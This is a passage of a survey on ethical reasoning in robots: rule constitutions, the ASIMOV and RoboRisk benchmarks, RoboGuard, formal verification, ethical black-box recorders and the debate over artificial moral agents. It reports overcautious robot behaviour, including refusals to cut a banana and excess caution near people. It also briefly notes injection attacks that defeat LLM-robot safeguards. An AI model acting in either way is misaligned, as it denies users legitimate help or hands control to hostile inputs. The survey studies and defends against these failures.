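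Ahn and colleagues then set up five harder scenes, with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. They compared prompts with and without the constitution, and added one that asked for unsafe tasks. The table shows how many of the tasks left after filtering were safe and feasible:

| Filter | Prompt asking for unsafe tasks | Prompt without rules | Prompt with the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
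| None | 13 of 49 (27%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Filter without rules | 11 of 43 (26%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Filter with the constitution | 13 of 15 (87%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

Checking the tasks a second time without rules did not help, so the improvement seems to come from the rules. But even with the constitution at both points, one in six of the remaining tasks was unsuitable. Ahn and colleagues concede that a prompt cannot guarantee compliance and that the robots still needed human supervision.

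The constitution also worked partly because it ruled out so much. Its ban on tasks involving people suits a robot that picks up snacks in an office, but would stop the care robot from handing anybody a tablet. Without the ban, the care robot would have to rely on the much vaguer rule against injuring people.

### Generating rules from pictures

Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wanted more specific rules than people are likely to think of. They took ordinary images of homes and offices from videos that robots and people had recorded. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several possible contexts for the new picture, instructions that would be good, bad or neutral in each, and rules to prevent the bad ones. For a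 picture with an added chainsaw, it wrote a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

This process produces thousands of rules, many of them similar. To make a constitution, the researchers could pick rules at random, have a language model summarise them, or merge them one at a time, adding a rule only if it was new and did not conflict with the others. Merging gave the best results.

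They then used a language model to revise the rules. The model generated a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, wrote an amendment to cover it, and repeated the process. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from making the cut that would save a patient. The amended law allows an injury that minimises harm overall, so the surgeon could operate. But this replaces a flat prohibition with a calculation of harm, which involves the same difficulties of prediction that Winfield's robots had.

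The same pictures supplied part of the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. A second part came from injury reports by about 100 US hospitals. A language model turned these reports into scenes, such as a school caretaker who has just mopped a hallway, with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. A third part contained ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction. People voted on whether instructions were desirable, which gave labels for 1,140 of the 2,273 evaluation instructions.

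Sermanet and colleagues found that a model could often answer the questions about generated pictures from the words alone, so they added 159 instructions that make sense only with the image, such as "place finger under this". These instructions are closer to what a robot faces, but they are a small part of the benchmark.

### Agreement with human judgements

The benchmark's main score, alignment, is the percentage of instructions on which the model's verdict matches the human label. The researchers tested 339 constitutions with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, first in ordinary conditions and then in a stress test that reversed the model's own sense of good and bad:

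| Constitution | Length in characters | Ordinary conditions | Stress test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

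The paper's headline figure of 84.3 percent is the average in the last row. In ordinary conditions, the same constitution raised agreement only from 83.6 to 87.7 percent. Some of that gain may come from a difference in the questions. Without a constitution, the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable, and with one they asked whether it broke the rules. They acknowledge that the first question is more ambiguous. Picking the best of 339 constitutions also tends to overstate how well the chosen one works.

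Short constitutions did surprisingly well. The three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent in ordinary conditions, and a 929-character text about what a good person would do scored 88.8, higher than the longest constitution in the table. The model evidently supplies most of the judgement. Long, specific rules are more useful when the model's judgement is unreliable, as in the stress test, because a model can follow a rule against leaving a fenced area without judging what is good or evil.

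Sermanet and colleagues also defend constitutions because people can read and edit them. That is a good argument for a constitution of 32 short rules, but it hardly applies to their best-performing constitution, which has roughly 50,000 words. They warn that it is hard to read and slows the model down. Amending a constitution can also make it worse, as happened with the Three Laws.

Some errors were comic. In a video call, the system refused to let somebody cut a banana because its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it counted as a living thing, though the researchers note that people disagree about whether it is. Another generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. The researchers recommend reviewing a constitution for each setting, since the door-handle rule might suit a hospital but a household would probably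 delete it.

For the care robot, such a review would involve looking for conflicts between rules, such as the fifth and twelfth rules of one generated constitution. The fifth requires the robot to report "any potential issues or concerns to the appropriate personnel", and the twelfth requires it to respect people's privacy. If the user refuses her tablet and asks the robot to keep quiet, the fifth rule supports calling the nurse, while the twelfth supports saying nothing. The constitution gives neither rule priority, so the model has to choose, and its choice may depend on how the user words her refusal.

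### Later benchmarks and Gemini Robotics

The first ASIMOV benchmark measures how well a model judges a scene that somebody else has chosen and described. A robot also has to notice danger itself and stay within its own physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added tests on videos and on physical limits, such as how far an arm may reach or how much force it may use. Leading models did worse with images and video than with text, and also had trouble with the physical limits of particular robots. Small models and those given less computing time usually did worse than the leading models. This is a problem for robots, which often need a small onboard model to respond quickly or work without a connection.

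Training a model to reason explicitly about safety limits before answering can help. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports that a model trained this way achieved state-of-the-art results on tasks that required pointing to something in an image while respecting a safety constraint.

Google DeepMind (2026) released the next reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, in April. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a blog post by the vendor Labellerr, reports that it improved on the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6 percent on written injury scenarios and 10 percent on video ones. ER 2 followed on 30 July. Hansen and Xu report that it outperformed ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also halted a humanoid when a person was close and resumed work only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results. Stopping when people are close is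 a useful safety feature, but in Moor's terms it needs little more than implicit ethics, and a care robot has to approach people to do its job.

Timing remains a problem. In a test of finding the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, ER 2 was off by an average of 0.96 seconds, which would be enough to overfill a cup. Hansen and Xu present this average as a strong result for a fast model.

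DeepMind introduced a third version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether a planner refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a stop when hardware fails or someone comes too close, keeps unsuitable tasks away from the action model, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous. The planner needs to screen tasks because action models have weaknesses. For example, Google DeepMind (2026) states that its on-device model has limited ability to handle unfamiliar tasks or control robots with many joints.

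A good score on such a benchmark does not mean that a robot is ready for a particular home. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests the model but does not certify the whole system or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), sets a stricter limit by telling users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare. That ban would probably cover a robot that manages somebody's heart tablets.

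### Turning rules into logic for the current scene

Hostile instructions can defeat the safeguards of robots run by language models, including commercial robots. This is one reason to add a guard that does not rely on the planner to produce safe plans. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes one such guard, RoboGuard, which uses a separate language model as its "root of trust", the component the rest of the guard relies on. This model turns general safety rules into constraints for the scene around the robot. A second component then uses formal methods to make the robot's plan satisfy those constraints.

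RoboGuard writes its constraints in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A plan satisfies a formula only if its whole sequence of steps does. A designer could use this to revise the rule that left the care robot standing beside its user until its battery ran out:

> ALWAYS (NOT ShareWithoutConsent) AND ((NOT GoToCharger) UNTIL SomeoneInformed)  (17)

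The first half of the formula forbids the robot to share health information without consent, and the second half forbids it to recharge before somebody knows about the missed dose. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the later event to happen, so a plan in which the robot only waits does not satisfy the formula. If the user consents, the robot can call the nurse and then recharge.

If she does not consent, and nobody else can inform the nurse, no plan satisfies both requirements. The software can detect this conflict before the robot moves, but someone still has to decide whether privacy or the report should take priority. Like Arkin's governor, RoboGuard depends on accurate perception, and its language model may interpret a rule incorrectly before the formal check begins.

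### Discrimination across many decisions

A guard that examines one plan at a time may miss discrimination, because each decision can look harmless alone. Suppose the care robot stands a metre away from one resident and two metres away from another. Neither distance breaks a rule against injury. The problem appears only if the robot keeps the greater distance from residents of one race or from those with a visible disability.

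*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests language models proposed for robots. It measures direct discrimination on tasks such as how close a robot should come to somebody, which facial expression it should show, rescue, and help at home. Other tasks assess safety in context. An earlier study had given reason for concern by finding that an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races.

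They describe the work as urgent because companies and researchers had already begun demonstrating such robots with real people. Their tests examine the models' decisions, so they cannot show how often a finished robot would act on them. But a robot that makes a biased choice about whom to help first can do harm with little movement. To detect this bias, a developer would have to repeat the same request many times, changing only the description of the person, or compare the robot's records across residents. The developer would still need such a test after adding "treat everyone equally" to the constitution.

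### From judging a scene to acting in it

Recent experiments with a robot arm show how far good judgement on paper can be from safe action. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, built a benchmark called RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. In every task a planner controls the arm and sees the results of what it does. The tasks fall into five groups:

| Group | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | Example |
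|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 29 | 3 | The user asks the arm to put an item into water, and the item is a phone |
| Plan repair | 21 | 4 | A laptop lies between a cup and its coaster |
| Sudden hazard | 15 | 2 | A cat jumps into the basket meant for a dumbbell |
| Injection | 12 | 2 | An instruction in the scene does not come from the user |
| Memory | 15 | 2 | The user asks for a pan that the arm moved earlier, while it was being heated |

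Zhu and colleagues tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 9.06 to 76.92 percent. "Harm" here includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand, so the rates of actual damage or injury may be lower. The highest figure matches ten harmful runs out of 13, so it probably comes from the physical tasks.

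In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. A model could easily do this even if it knows that water damages phones. The instruction in that kind of task mentions only "the item on the left", so the model has to recognise the phone in the image, realise that the water would damage it and stop in time. When a written question names the phone, the model doesn't have to recognise it in an image.

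To reduce the harm, Zhu and colleagues added three checks, which they call gates, and a written safety policy for the gates and the planner. The first gate checks the user's request and can end the task. The second checks each action before the arm carries it out. The third checks steps that may be impossible to undo, such as opening the gripper or pouring. Each gate compares a safety score with a threshold, much like the 2026 neuro-symbolic governor, but also uses the current camera images. If the second or third gate rejects an action or step, the planner has to propose another.

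GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model, took about 20 seconds per check, and each task needed ten or more checks, so the arm would have spent over three minutes waiting. The researchers therefore switched to a faster "decision model", which returns a score without writing an explanation. This makes the gates practical, but unlike AutoRT's filter, they don't provide reasons.

The gates reduced harm for all six models and largely preserved their ability to finish tasks. With the gates, four of the models caused no harm on the physical arm. This result is encouraging, but it rests on only 13 tasks. If these count as independent trials, a robot that causes harm on 20 percent of tasks would still get through all 13 without causing harm about once in 18 attempts. The planner and the gates also share one policy, so a hazard that its writers forgot is missing from the planner's instructions and from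 all three gates.

Some models became too cautious when people were near the physical arm, although they worked smoothly in similar simulated scenes. Zhu and colleagues call this the Human-Presence Gap. It would seriously handicap the care robot, which works near people all day.

RoboRisk would not count that caution as harm. A robot that stays safe without finishing its task is usually scored as "safe incomplete", so one that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero. It would also get full marks on the 29 simulated refusal tasks, which make up about 32 percent of the simulated set. Zhu and colleagues report safe successes alongside harm to identify such robots. Doing nothing is usually harmless for a robot arm at a table, but not for the care robot when a heart tablet is overdue.

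## Proving, testing and recording ethical behaviour

Zhu and colleagues tested robots on 105 tasks, but a robot in a home will eventually face a situation that is not among them. Formal verification checks mathematically that a program has a stated property in every situation included in a model of that program. Research on ethical robots mostly uses a form of it called model checking. A tool called a model checker tries every input the software could receive, follows each one to the state it leads to, and continues until there are no new states. If the property fails anywhere, the model checker reports the steps that led there.

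### Checking the consequence engine

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to the consequence engine, the component that simulates a robot's possible actions and picks the least harmful. The original engine ran in Python and their model checker required Java, so they wrote a new version. The new version also replaced the e-puck's weighted sum with a strict order of priority. It first keeps the actions that are least bad for humans, then chooses among those by their effect on the robot.

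The engine first ran in a small simulated world, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two "humans" had a 50 percent chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. It did prove the weaker property that a human never falls in if the robot detects that the human is in danger and has a safe path to them.

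The three researchers then checked the engine without any grid. It had to choose among four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker covered them all. The main property was:

> If the engine selects action a₁ and predicts that a₁ leaves the human in the hole, then it predicts the same for a₂, a₃ and a₄  (18)

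The robot lets the human fall only if it predicts that every alternative would end the same way. The researchers proved similar properties for the other outcomes, establishing that the engine applied the priorities they intended.

This proof covers the choice the engine makes once it has its predictions. The model checker supplied those predictions, so the engine never used a sensor or ran a simulation. If a real simulator misses a hole, the robot may drive past somebody who is about to fall, and property 18 still holds because the engine predicted no fall. A care robot that wrongly predicts a missed tablet is harmless would pass for the same reason.

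A proof also covers only the properties that somebody has stated. The NAO that went to the slower of two people would satisfy property 18 if it could save only one of them, because the property doesn't specify whom to save first. Somebody would have to add a property about urgency, and a designer who thought to do that might already have programmed the robot to take urgency into account.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that their engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. They expect this to be too simple for many situations, especially for home robots that have to balance privacy against reporting.

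### An ethical layer that adds its own options

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, redesigned the NAO's ethical layer around the three qualities named in the title. The layer sits between the software that chooses tasks and the software that turns them into movements. A simulation module predicts the result of each task that the controller proposes. If the human would come too close to danger whichever proposed task the robot performed, a planner module adds new tasks and the simulation module tests those too. An ethical decision module then picks one task, and a recorder logs the process.

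A "proactive" layer can propose actions as well as veto them. Unlike Arkin's military governor, it could propose calling the nurse, if its planner had a method for generating that action. The NAO's planner had a method for only one problem. It picked three points on the human's predicted path where the robot could step in, and Bremner and colleagues concede that this method does not generalise well.

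The decision module uses belief-desire-intention programming, in which software stores information about the world as "beliefs", long-term goals as "desires" and the goals it is currently pursuing as "intentions". One of the NAO's beliefs, for example, was that the human was close to danger. Rules determine what the software does when it has certain beliefs. The module needed no goals because it only compared tasks.

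"Transparent" means that people can inspect this reasoning. The NAO's earlier layer combined safety and obedience in a single score, and a score of 0.25 gives little idea of which one decided the matter. The new module compares tasks on one measure at a time:

> Task t₁ is better than t₂ if it does better on the first of these measures that separates them: the human's distance from danger; the robot's distance from the place it was ordered to go; the robot's own distance from danger; the length of its walk or wait  (19)

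A measure separates two tasks only if at least one scores below a set threshold. If both tasks leave the human far enough from danger, the module moves on to obedience. This also avoids the earlier layer's problem, in which an order could outweigh a partial rescue.

The first three measures follow Asimov's laws, which Bremner and colleagues used only as an example. A designer could replace the laws with another set of rules, as long as each rule produces a number that the module can use to compare tasks. Distance from danger is easy to express as a number, but respect for a refusal is much harder.

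The team tested the layer with two NAOs, one of them playing the human, while four external cameras tracked both. Four experiments repeated Vanderelst and Winfield's and had the same outcomes. In the fifth, the team switched on the last measure in rule 19, which favours arriving early and waiting when the human is still far from danger. The robot then waited in the human's path instead of approaching from the side, which made the interception more reliable but moved it closer to the danger.

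For that experiment the team also cut the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, because the arena was small. With the original thresholds, the robot's own safety would probably have determined where it stopped the human, and the rule about waiting would have had no effect. A designer can therefore change a robot's priorities without changing its list of rules. Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each experiment, so the tests show what the robot can do but not how often it succeeds.

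### How far the proof reached

"Verifiable" means engineers can check the decision module against its rules before anyone uses the robot. Bremner and colleagues wrote software that automatically translates the module from Python into a form their model checker can read, which is less error-prone than rewriting it by hand. They then checked three properties, one for each of Asimov's laws.

| Tasks to compare | Extra assumptions | States | Time per property |
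|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The extra assumptions rule out circles, in which the first task beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Without these assumptions, the model checker quickly found cases in which the robot selected no task. Distances cannot form a circle, so the assumptions are reasonable here, but a designer who used other measures would have to check them again. Bremner and colleagues also describe a method for monitoring such assumptions while the robot runs, so that it can react if it enters conditions that the proof did not cover.

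In the rescue experiments, the NAO compared five tasks, two from its controller and three from its planner, but the proof covers no more than three tasks. The module compares tasks in pairs, so a fault that appears only with five seems unlikely, but exhaustive checking is meant to replace this kind of judgement.

People also have to check the formulas, because a model checker tests whatever formula it receives and cannot detect that it expresses the wrong law. In the published paper, the formulas for the first and third laws do not match the descriptions beside them. The first reverses the two tasks, and the third swaps the human's danger with the robot's. These are probably printing errors, since the three formulas as printed could not all have passed the check.

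Bremner and colleagues believe that theirs was the first formally verified ethical robot, though they demonstrated it only in a simple laboratory scenario. Their proof shows that the robot chooses for the right reasons, given its beliefs, but they do not claim that it always does the right thing.

### Where the facts come from

Dennis and Fisher argue that explicit ethical reasoning would be hard to build even if philosophers agreed on ethics. Some of the practical requirements conflict. A designer could use mathematical optimisation to balance several ethical considerations at once, but the result would be hard to explain or verify. Explicit rules are easier to inspect, but they soon multiply. One version of the Andersons' eldercare principle divides the possible comparisons between actions into 13 regions, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes. The robot may also have only a fraction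 of a second to apply the rules.

The largest gap in the evidence is that both proofs take as given a prediction or belief from other software. Dennis and Fisher therefore propose several "evidential reasoners", each assessing the robot's options on one ethical feature, and a central "arbiter" that decides between the options. In the care robot, one reasoner could estimate medical risk from a doctor's figures, another could track what the user has said about her refusal, and a third could check who is allowed to know about it. Engineers could verify the arbiter by model checking and test each reasoner in whatever way suits it.

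The arbiter could be fairly general because it only compares assessments, but the reasoners would have to be more specific. A reasoner that judges privacy correctly for a family that shares all its medical news may be wrong about another family. It is also unclear how finely to divide the features. The ETHAN system treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft as separate principles, although both concern safety. An arbiter that counted violations would then give safety more weight than privacy just because its designer had split safety in two. Dennis and Fisher leave such choices open. They say their design solves none of the difficulties they list, but it does let engineers work on them separately.

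### What each kind of test can show

Proof is one of four ways to examine a robot before it goes into use:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The software follows a stated rule for every input in the model | Whether the inputs are true and the rule is right |
| Simulation | How often an outcome occurs, including outcomes too dangerous to stage | Whether real people and sensors behave like the simulated ones |
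| Physical trial | Whether the robot works with real motors, delays and errors | Situations that the researchers did not stage |
| Benchmark | How different models do on the same tasks | Tasks that are not on the list |

The rescue problem with two people gave a different result under each of the first three methods. The proof showed that the robot saves anyone it can safely reach. A probabilistic analysis of the same simulated grid found that the first human never fell into the hole, while the second fell in with a probability of about 72 percent. The physical e-pucks often rescued neither "human".

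These results are compatible because the set-ups differed. On the grid, the robot always moved first to a far corner near its goal, which left the hole between it and the second human. The e-pucks could not cross the arena in one step. The team discovered the e-pucks' dithering by watching real robots.

For the care robot, proof would suit the rule about telling the nurse, because the rule is short and breaking it could have serious consequences. Trials with people would be a better test of whether the robot can distinguish a refusal from a joke.

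### The ethical black box

None of these methods explains an accident that happens anyway. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) specifies that these should include the internal states of the ethical governor. An investigator could then distinguish a robot that failed to detect a missed dose from one that detected it but gave priority to its battery. Bremner and colleagues' NAO robot had such a recorder, which stored timestamped records of the tasks the robot considered, their scores, the robot's beliefs and the comparison that settled the choice.

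*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. One record must name the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. The others can hold motor commands, battery level, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, instructions, and each decision and the reason for it.

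Nearly all the operational fields are optional, however, including the one for decisions, so a robot could meet the draft's requirements while recording little more than the time. This flexibility makes sense for a first draft that has to fit many kinds of robot, but anyone investigating a care robot would need a record of its decisions.

The recorder overwrites its oldest records when it is full. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and one in a car may keep only 30 seconds. A missed dose of medicine may take days to cause harm, so a care robot with a similar capacity could erase the record of its decision before anyone knew there was something to investigate. Records of decisions take up much less space than images, so a designer could set the recorder to keep them for longer.

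### Using the log in an inquiry

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional case in which an elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and her robot does not raise the alarm. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub, had asked aloud for help with the connection, and was getting faulty data from its sensors. The log has no record of the fall and doesn't explain the sensor faults, but a cleaner tells the investigators that she wipes the robot with disinfectant.

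The investigators arrange the facts in a graph of causes, and can test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to report it. They recommend that the robot have a backup connection through the mobile network and report connection faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

The recorder has also been tested with real equipment. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two accidents staged in February 2024 with an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps its user lift things. Volunteers acted out a warehouse scuffle in which one man fell, then an accident in which a box hit the man wearing the exoskeleton. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the script, interviewed the witnesses and read a log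 of 12 values per second.

In the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero at the moment of the fall. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, which the team had disconnected as planned. In a real inquiry, they might also have had to rule out a fault in the wireless link to the recorder. They could not determine whether the wearer had pushed his colleague in the first accident. The log showed no arm movement, but an unplanned fault had stopped it from recording the muscle sensors.

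The trial suggests that outsiders can use a log alongside witness accounts, but that a gap in the log can leave the main question unanswered. The trial was a single staged event. It also did not test whether a record of ethical reasoning helps an inquiry, because the exoskeleton made no ethical choices.

### Who reads the log, and the cost to privacy

Bremner and colleagues object that companies have let only their own experts read the recorders in partly autonomous vehicles, and they want outsiders to have access. The 2020 paper on accident investigation proposes a team with an independent leader, independent experts on robots and human-robot interaction, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and an engineer from the manufacturer. It also notes that social robots had no equivalent of an air accident investigation agency, so a family like Rose's would have depended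 on the manufacturer's goodwill.

The log's purpose is also in dispute. Winfield and Jirotka want it to help establish accountability and responsibility. In aviation, by contrast, investigators may use their evidence only to improve safety, so that people can speak without fear of punishment. A nurse who could lose her job because of a log would have a reason to tell investigators less.

Recording a robot's behaviour in a home could seriously reduce privacy. Pepper has four microphones and two colour cameras, and Winfield and colleagues would expect its recorder to store sampled images and sound, the robot's position and, ideally, the raw audio and text of what people say to it. That amounts to continuous surveillance of the user and any visitors. If the user refuses a pill and asks the robot to keep quiet about it, the log will still contain her refusal, and the manager of her care home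 might read it during an unrelated inquiry.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* lists several research questions about recording, including what to record, how often, and how to keep it private. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues proposed experiments on what a log must contain to be useful to investigators. Leaving out sound would protect the user's privacy, but an investigator who read "user refused" could not check whether the robot had misheard her. A designer could compromise by keeping a few seconds of encrypted sound around each instruction and releasing only the records relevant to the accident. The user would still have to trust whoever decides which records are relevant.

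## Should robots reason about ethics, or should designers settle it?

Proofs, trials and recorders help people check a robot's ethical reasoning, but they don't settle whether a robot should reason about ethics at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly do. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about moral questions without live human input and considers more than safety, which is close to Moor's explicit ethical agent. Designers could instead make the ethical decisions in advance by choosing what the robot can do, how it looks and who can stop it.

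### The case for ethical reasoning

The best-known argument for letting robots reason about ethics is that designers cannot foresee every situation. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), argued in a 2006 article with Iva Smit that systems would need "ethical subroutines" of their own as they became more sophisticated and worked in more settings. The Andersons wanted explicit principles partly for the same reason.

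The Andersons also argue, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), that machines already act in ways that matter ethically, even when no life is at stake. Eight co-authors answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins in the paper, mostly in separate replies. One of them, the philosopher Fabio Fossa, reasons that if a task requires moral judgement from a person, a machine that takes over the whole task takes over that part too. A designer could make the machine stop whenever a moral question arises, but it would then no longer work on its own and lose much of its appeal.

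The Andersons have long made another argument, that people can inspect explicit rules. Building such robots may also clarify ethics itself, because a programmer has to spell out what a theory leaves vague. The computer scientist James Gips suggested this in 1994, and Wallach and Allen later argued for it.

Poulsen and the Andersons add that there are too few human carers. This shortage is a reason to build care robots whether or not they reason about ethics, and the evidence that they would relieve it is mixed. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, cites a study of a Japanese nursing home that was trying out care robots. The robots did not save labour, and staff had new tasks that involved more contact with the robots than with the residents.

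### Whether ethical robots are inevitable

Allen and Wallach called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can work in a morally serious setting without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home could do harm, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their main example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. Lives may depend on the estimate, but a human operator decides what to do. They add that if every device that could do harm needed moral reasoning, and leaking personal data counted as harm, even an internet-connected kettle would need it.

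Several defenders of ethical robots accept much of this. In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and Poulsen does not think inevitability would be a reason to build them. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, agree that a toaster only has to be safe and reliable, and note that an outcome can be inevitable without being good.

The objection therefore succeeds, but Fossa's narrower point still holds. Corti always has an operator beside it, whereas the care robot may be alone with its user at two in the morning. Whatever the robot then does about the tablet will apply someone's moral judgement, but that judgement could be the designer's.

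### When safety is not enough

Machine ethicists also say that moral reasoning would stop robots from harming people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers already have ways to prevent harm, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, and that people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. Makers who want a safe robot should call it "safe", because calling it "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them. Anyone who still wants to call a robot moral has to explain what a moral robot offers beyond safety.

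Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of case in which safety alone is not enough to guide a robot. A robot that is merely safe will not push anyone into a river, but it also will not rescue someone who has fallen in. A robot that assigns patients to treatment may have to put one person's safety before another's. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses medicine and a robot built only for safety keeps pressing her to take it. Fossa gives a starker example, in which a patient of sound judgement decides to stop eating and her robot keeps feeding her, without physically hurting her.

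These cases meet the challenge, because each involves a moral question that safety engineering does not answer. But they do not show that the robot has to answer it, since a designer could program the care robot to accept the refusal of a vitamin and report the refusal of a heart tablet. Alejandro Rosas, who also co-wrote the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, thinks that the healthcare robots of the time needed only such rules, because a patient's needs and requests are facts that a programmer can link to actions. He would reserve explicit moral reasoning for robots that can learn about any subject and move about freely, which were a remote prospect in 2019. Robots that run on vision-language models are somewhat closer to this, since they can already describe much of what happens in a home.

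Part of this dispute is about labels. Formosa and Ryan count a car as a basic moral agent if, when a crash is unavoidable, it swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians because that maximises happiness. By that standard, the care robot might also be a moral agent if it used a table of medicines that weighs harm against consent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept the same table as a safety feature. The real disagreement is about how much the designer should decide beforehand and how much the robot should work out on the spot.

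### Complexity and trust

In their argument from unforeseen situations, Wallach and Allen assume that complex robots will work in places where surprises are dangerous. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would keep such robots out of those places. Google's AlphaGo makes moves that its designers cannot predict, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Robbins later called a similar approach "envelopment". For example, a dishwasher works inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone, whereas a humanoid washing dishes at a sink might.

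Formosa and Ryan reply that confinement has drawbacks. If self-driving cars could use only special zones, people everywhere else would remain exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous. A home is also hard to control, because visitors arrive and people move furniture. But a designer can still restrict a robot's tasks in an unpredictable home.

Winfield rejects the argument from complexity for a different reason. He thinks every robot is somewhat unpredictable because the world is, so complexity is no special reason to add ethics. He would also require stricter verification for ethical robots than for others. His own experiments support this caution, since the NAO went to the wrong person first because of its ethical layer. The replies show that the drawbacks of confinement sometimes outweigh its benefits, but they don't show that moral reasoning would make a robot's behaviour less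 surprising.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to argue both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that ethics will make people trust them. The philosopher Erica Neely objects, in a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, that we trust people who are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictable behaviour from trust based on understanding why somebody acts. An ethical robot might gain the second kind and lose some of the first, so they conclude that considerations of trust do not support either side.

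That seems right, and it leaves the original claim unsupported. Winfield notes that without field trials, nobody can know whether ethical robots would increase public trust. He expects explanations to matter more, and suggests that an elderly person should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. A robot with a short list of fixed rules could answer that question at least as well as one that reasons through each case anew.

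### The fourth glass of wine

A robot that understands ethics might refuse to take part in wrongdoing, but Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that it would know what counts as wrong. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but a breathalyser stops the car from starting. In another, an elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

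The defenders disagree about whether the robot should bring the wine. Poulsen puts wellbeing before pleasure, which suggests the robot should refuse. The Andersons would have it refuse and contact the doctor if the doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking. Formosa and Ryan think a relative in the same position should usually fetch the wine, because we do not normally override other people's choices to improve their health. Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's purpose. A robot that looks after someone's health, with their consent, should probably refuse, though perhaps not in palliative care. A robot that serves as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine, much as a reaching tool picks up whatever its owner points it at.

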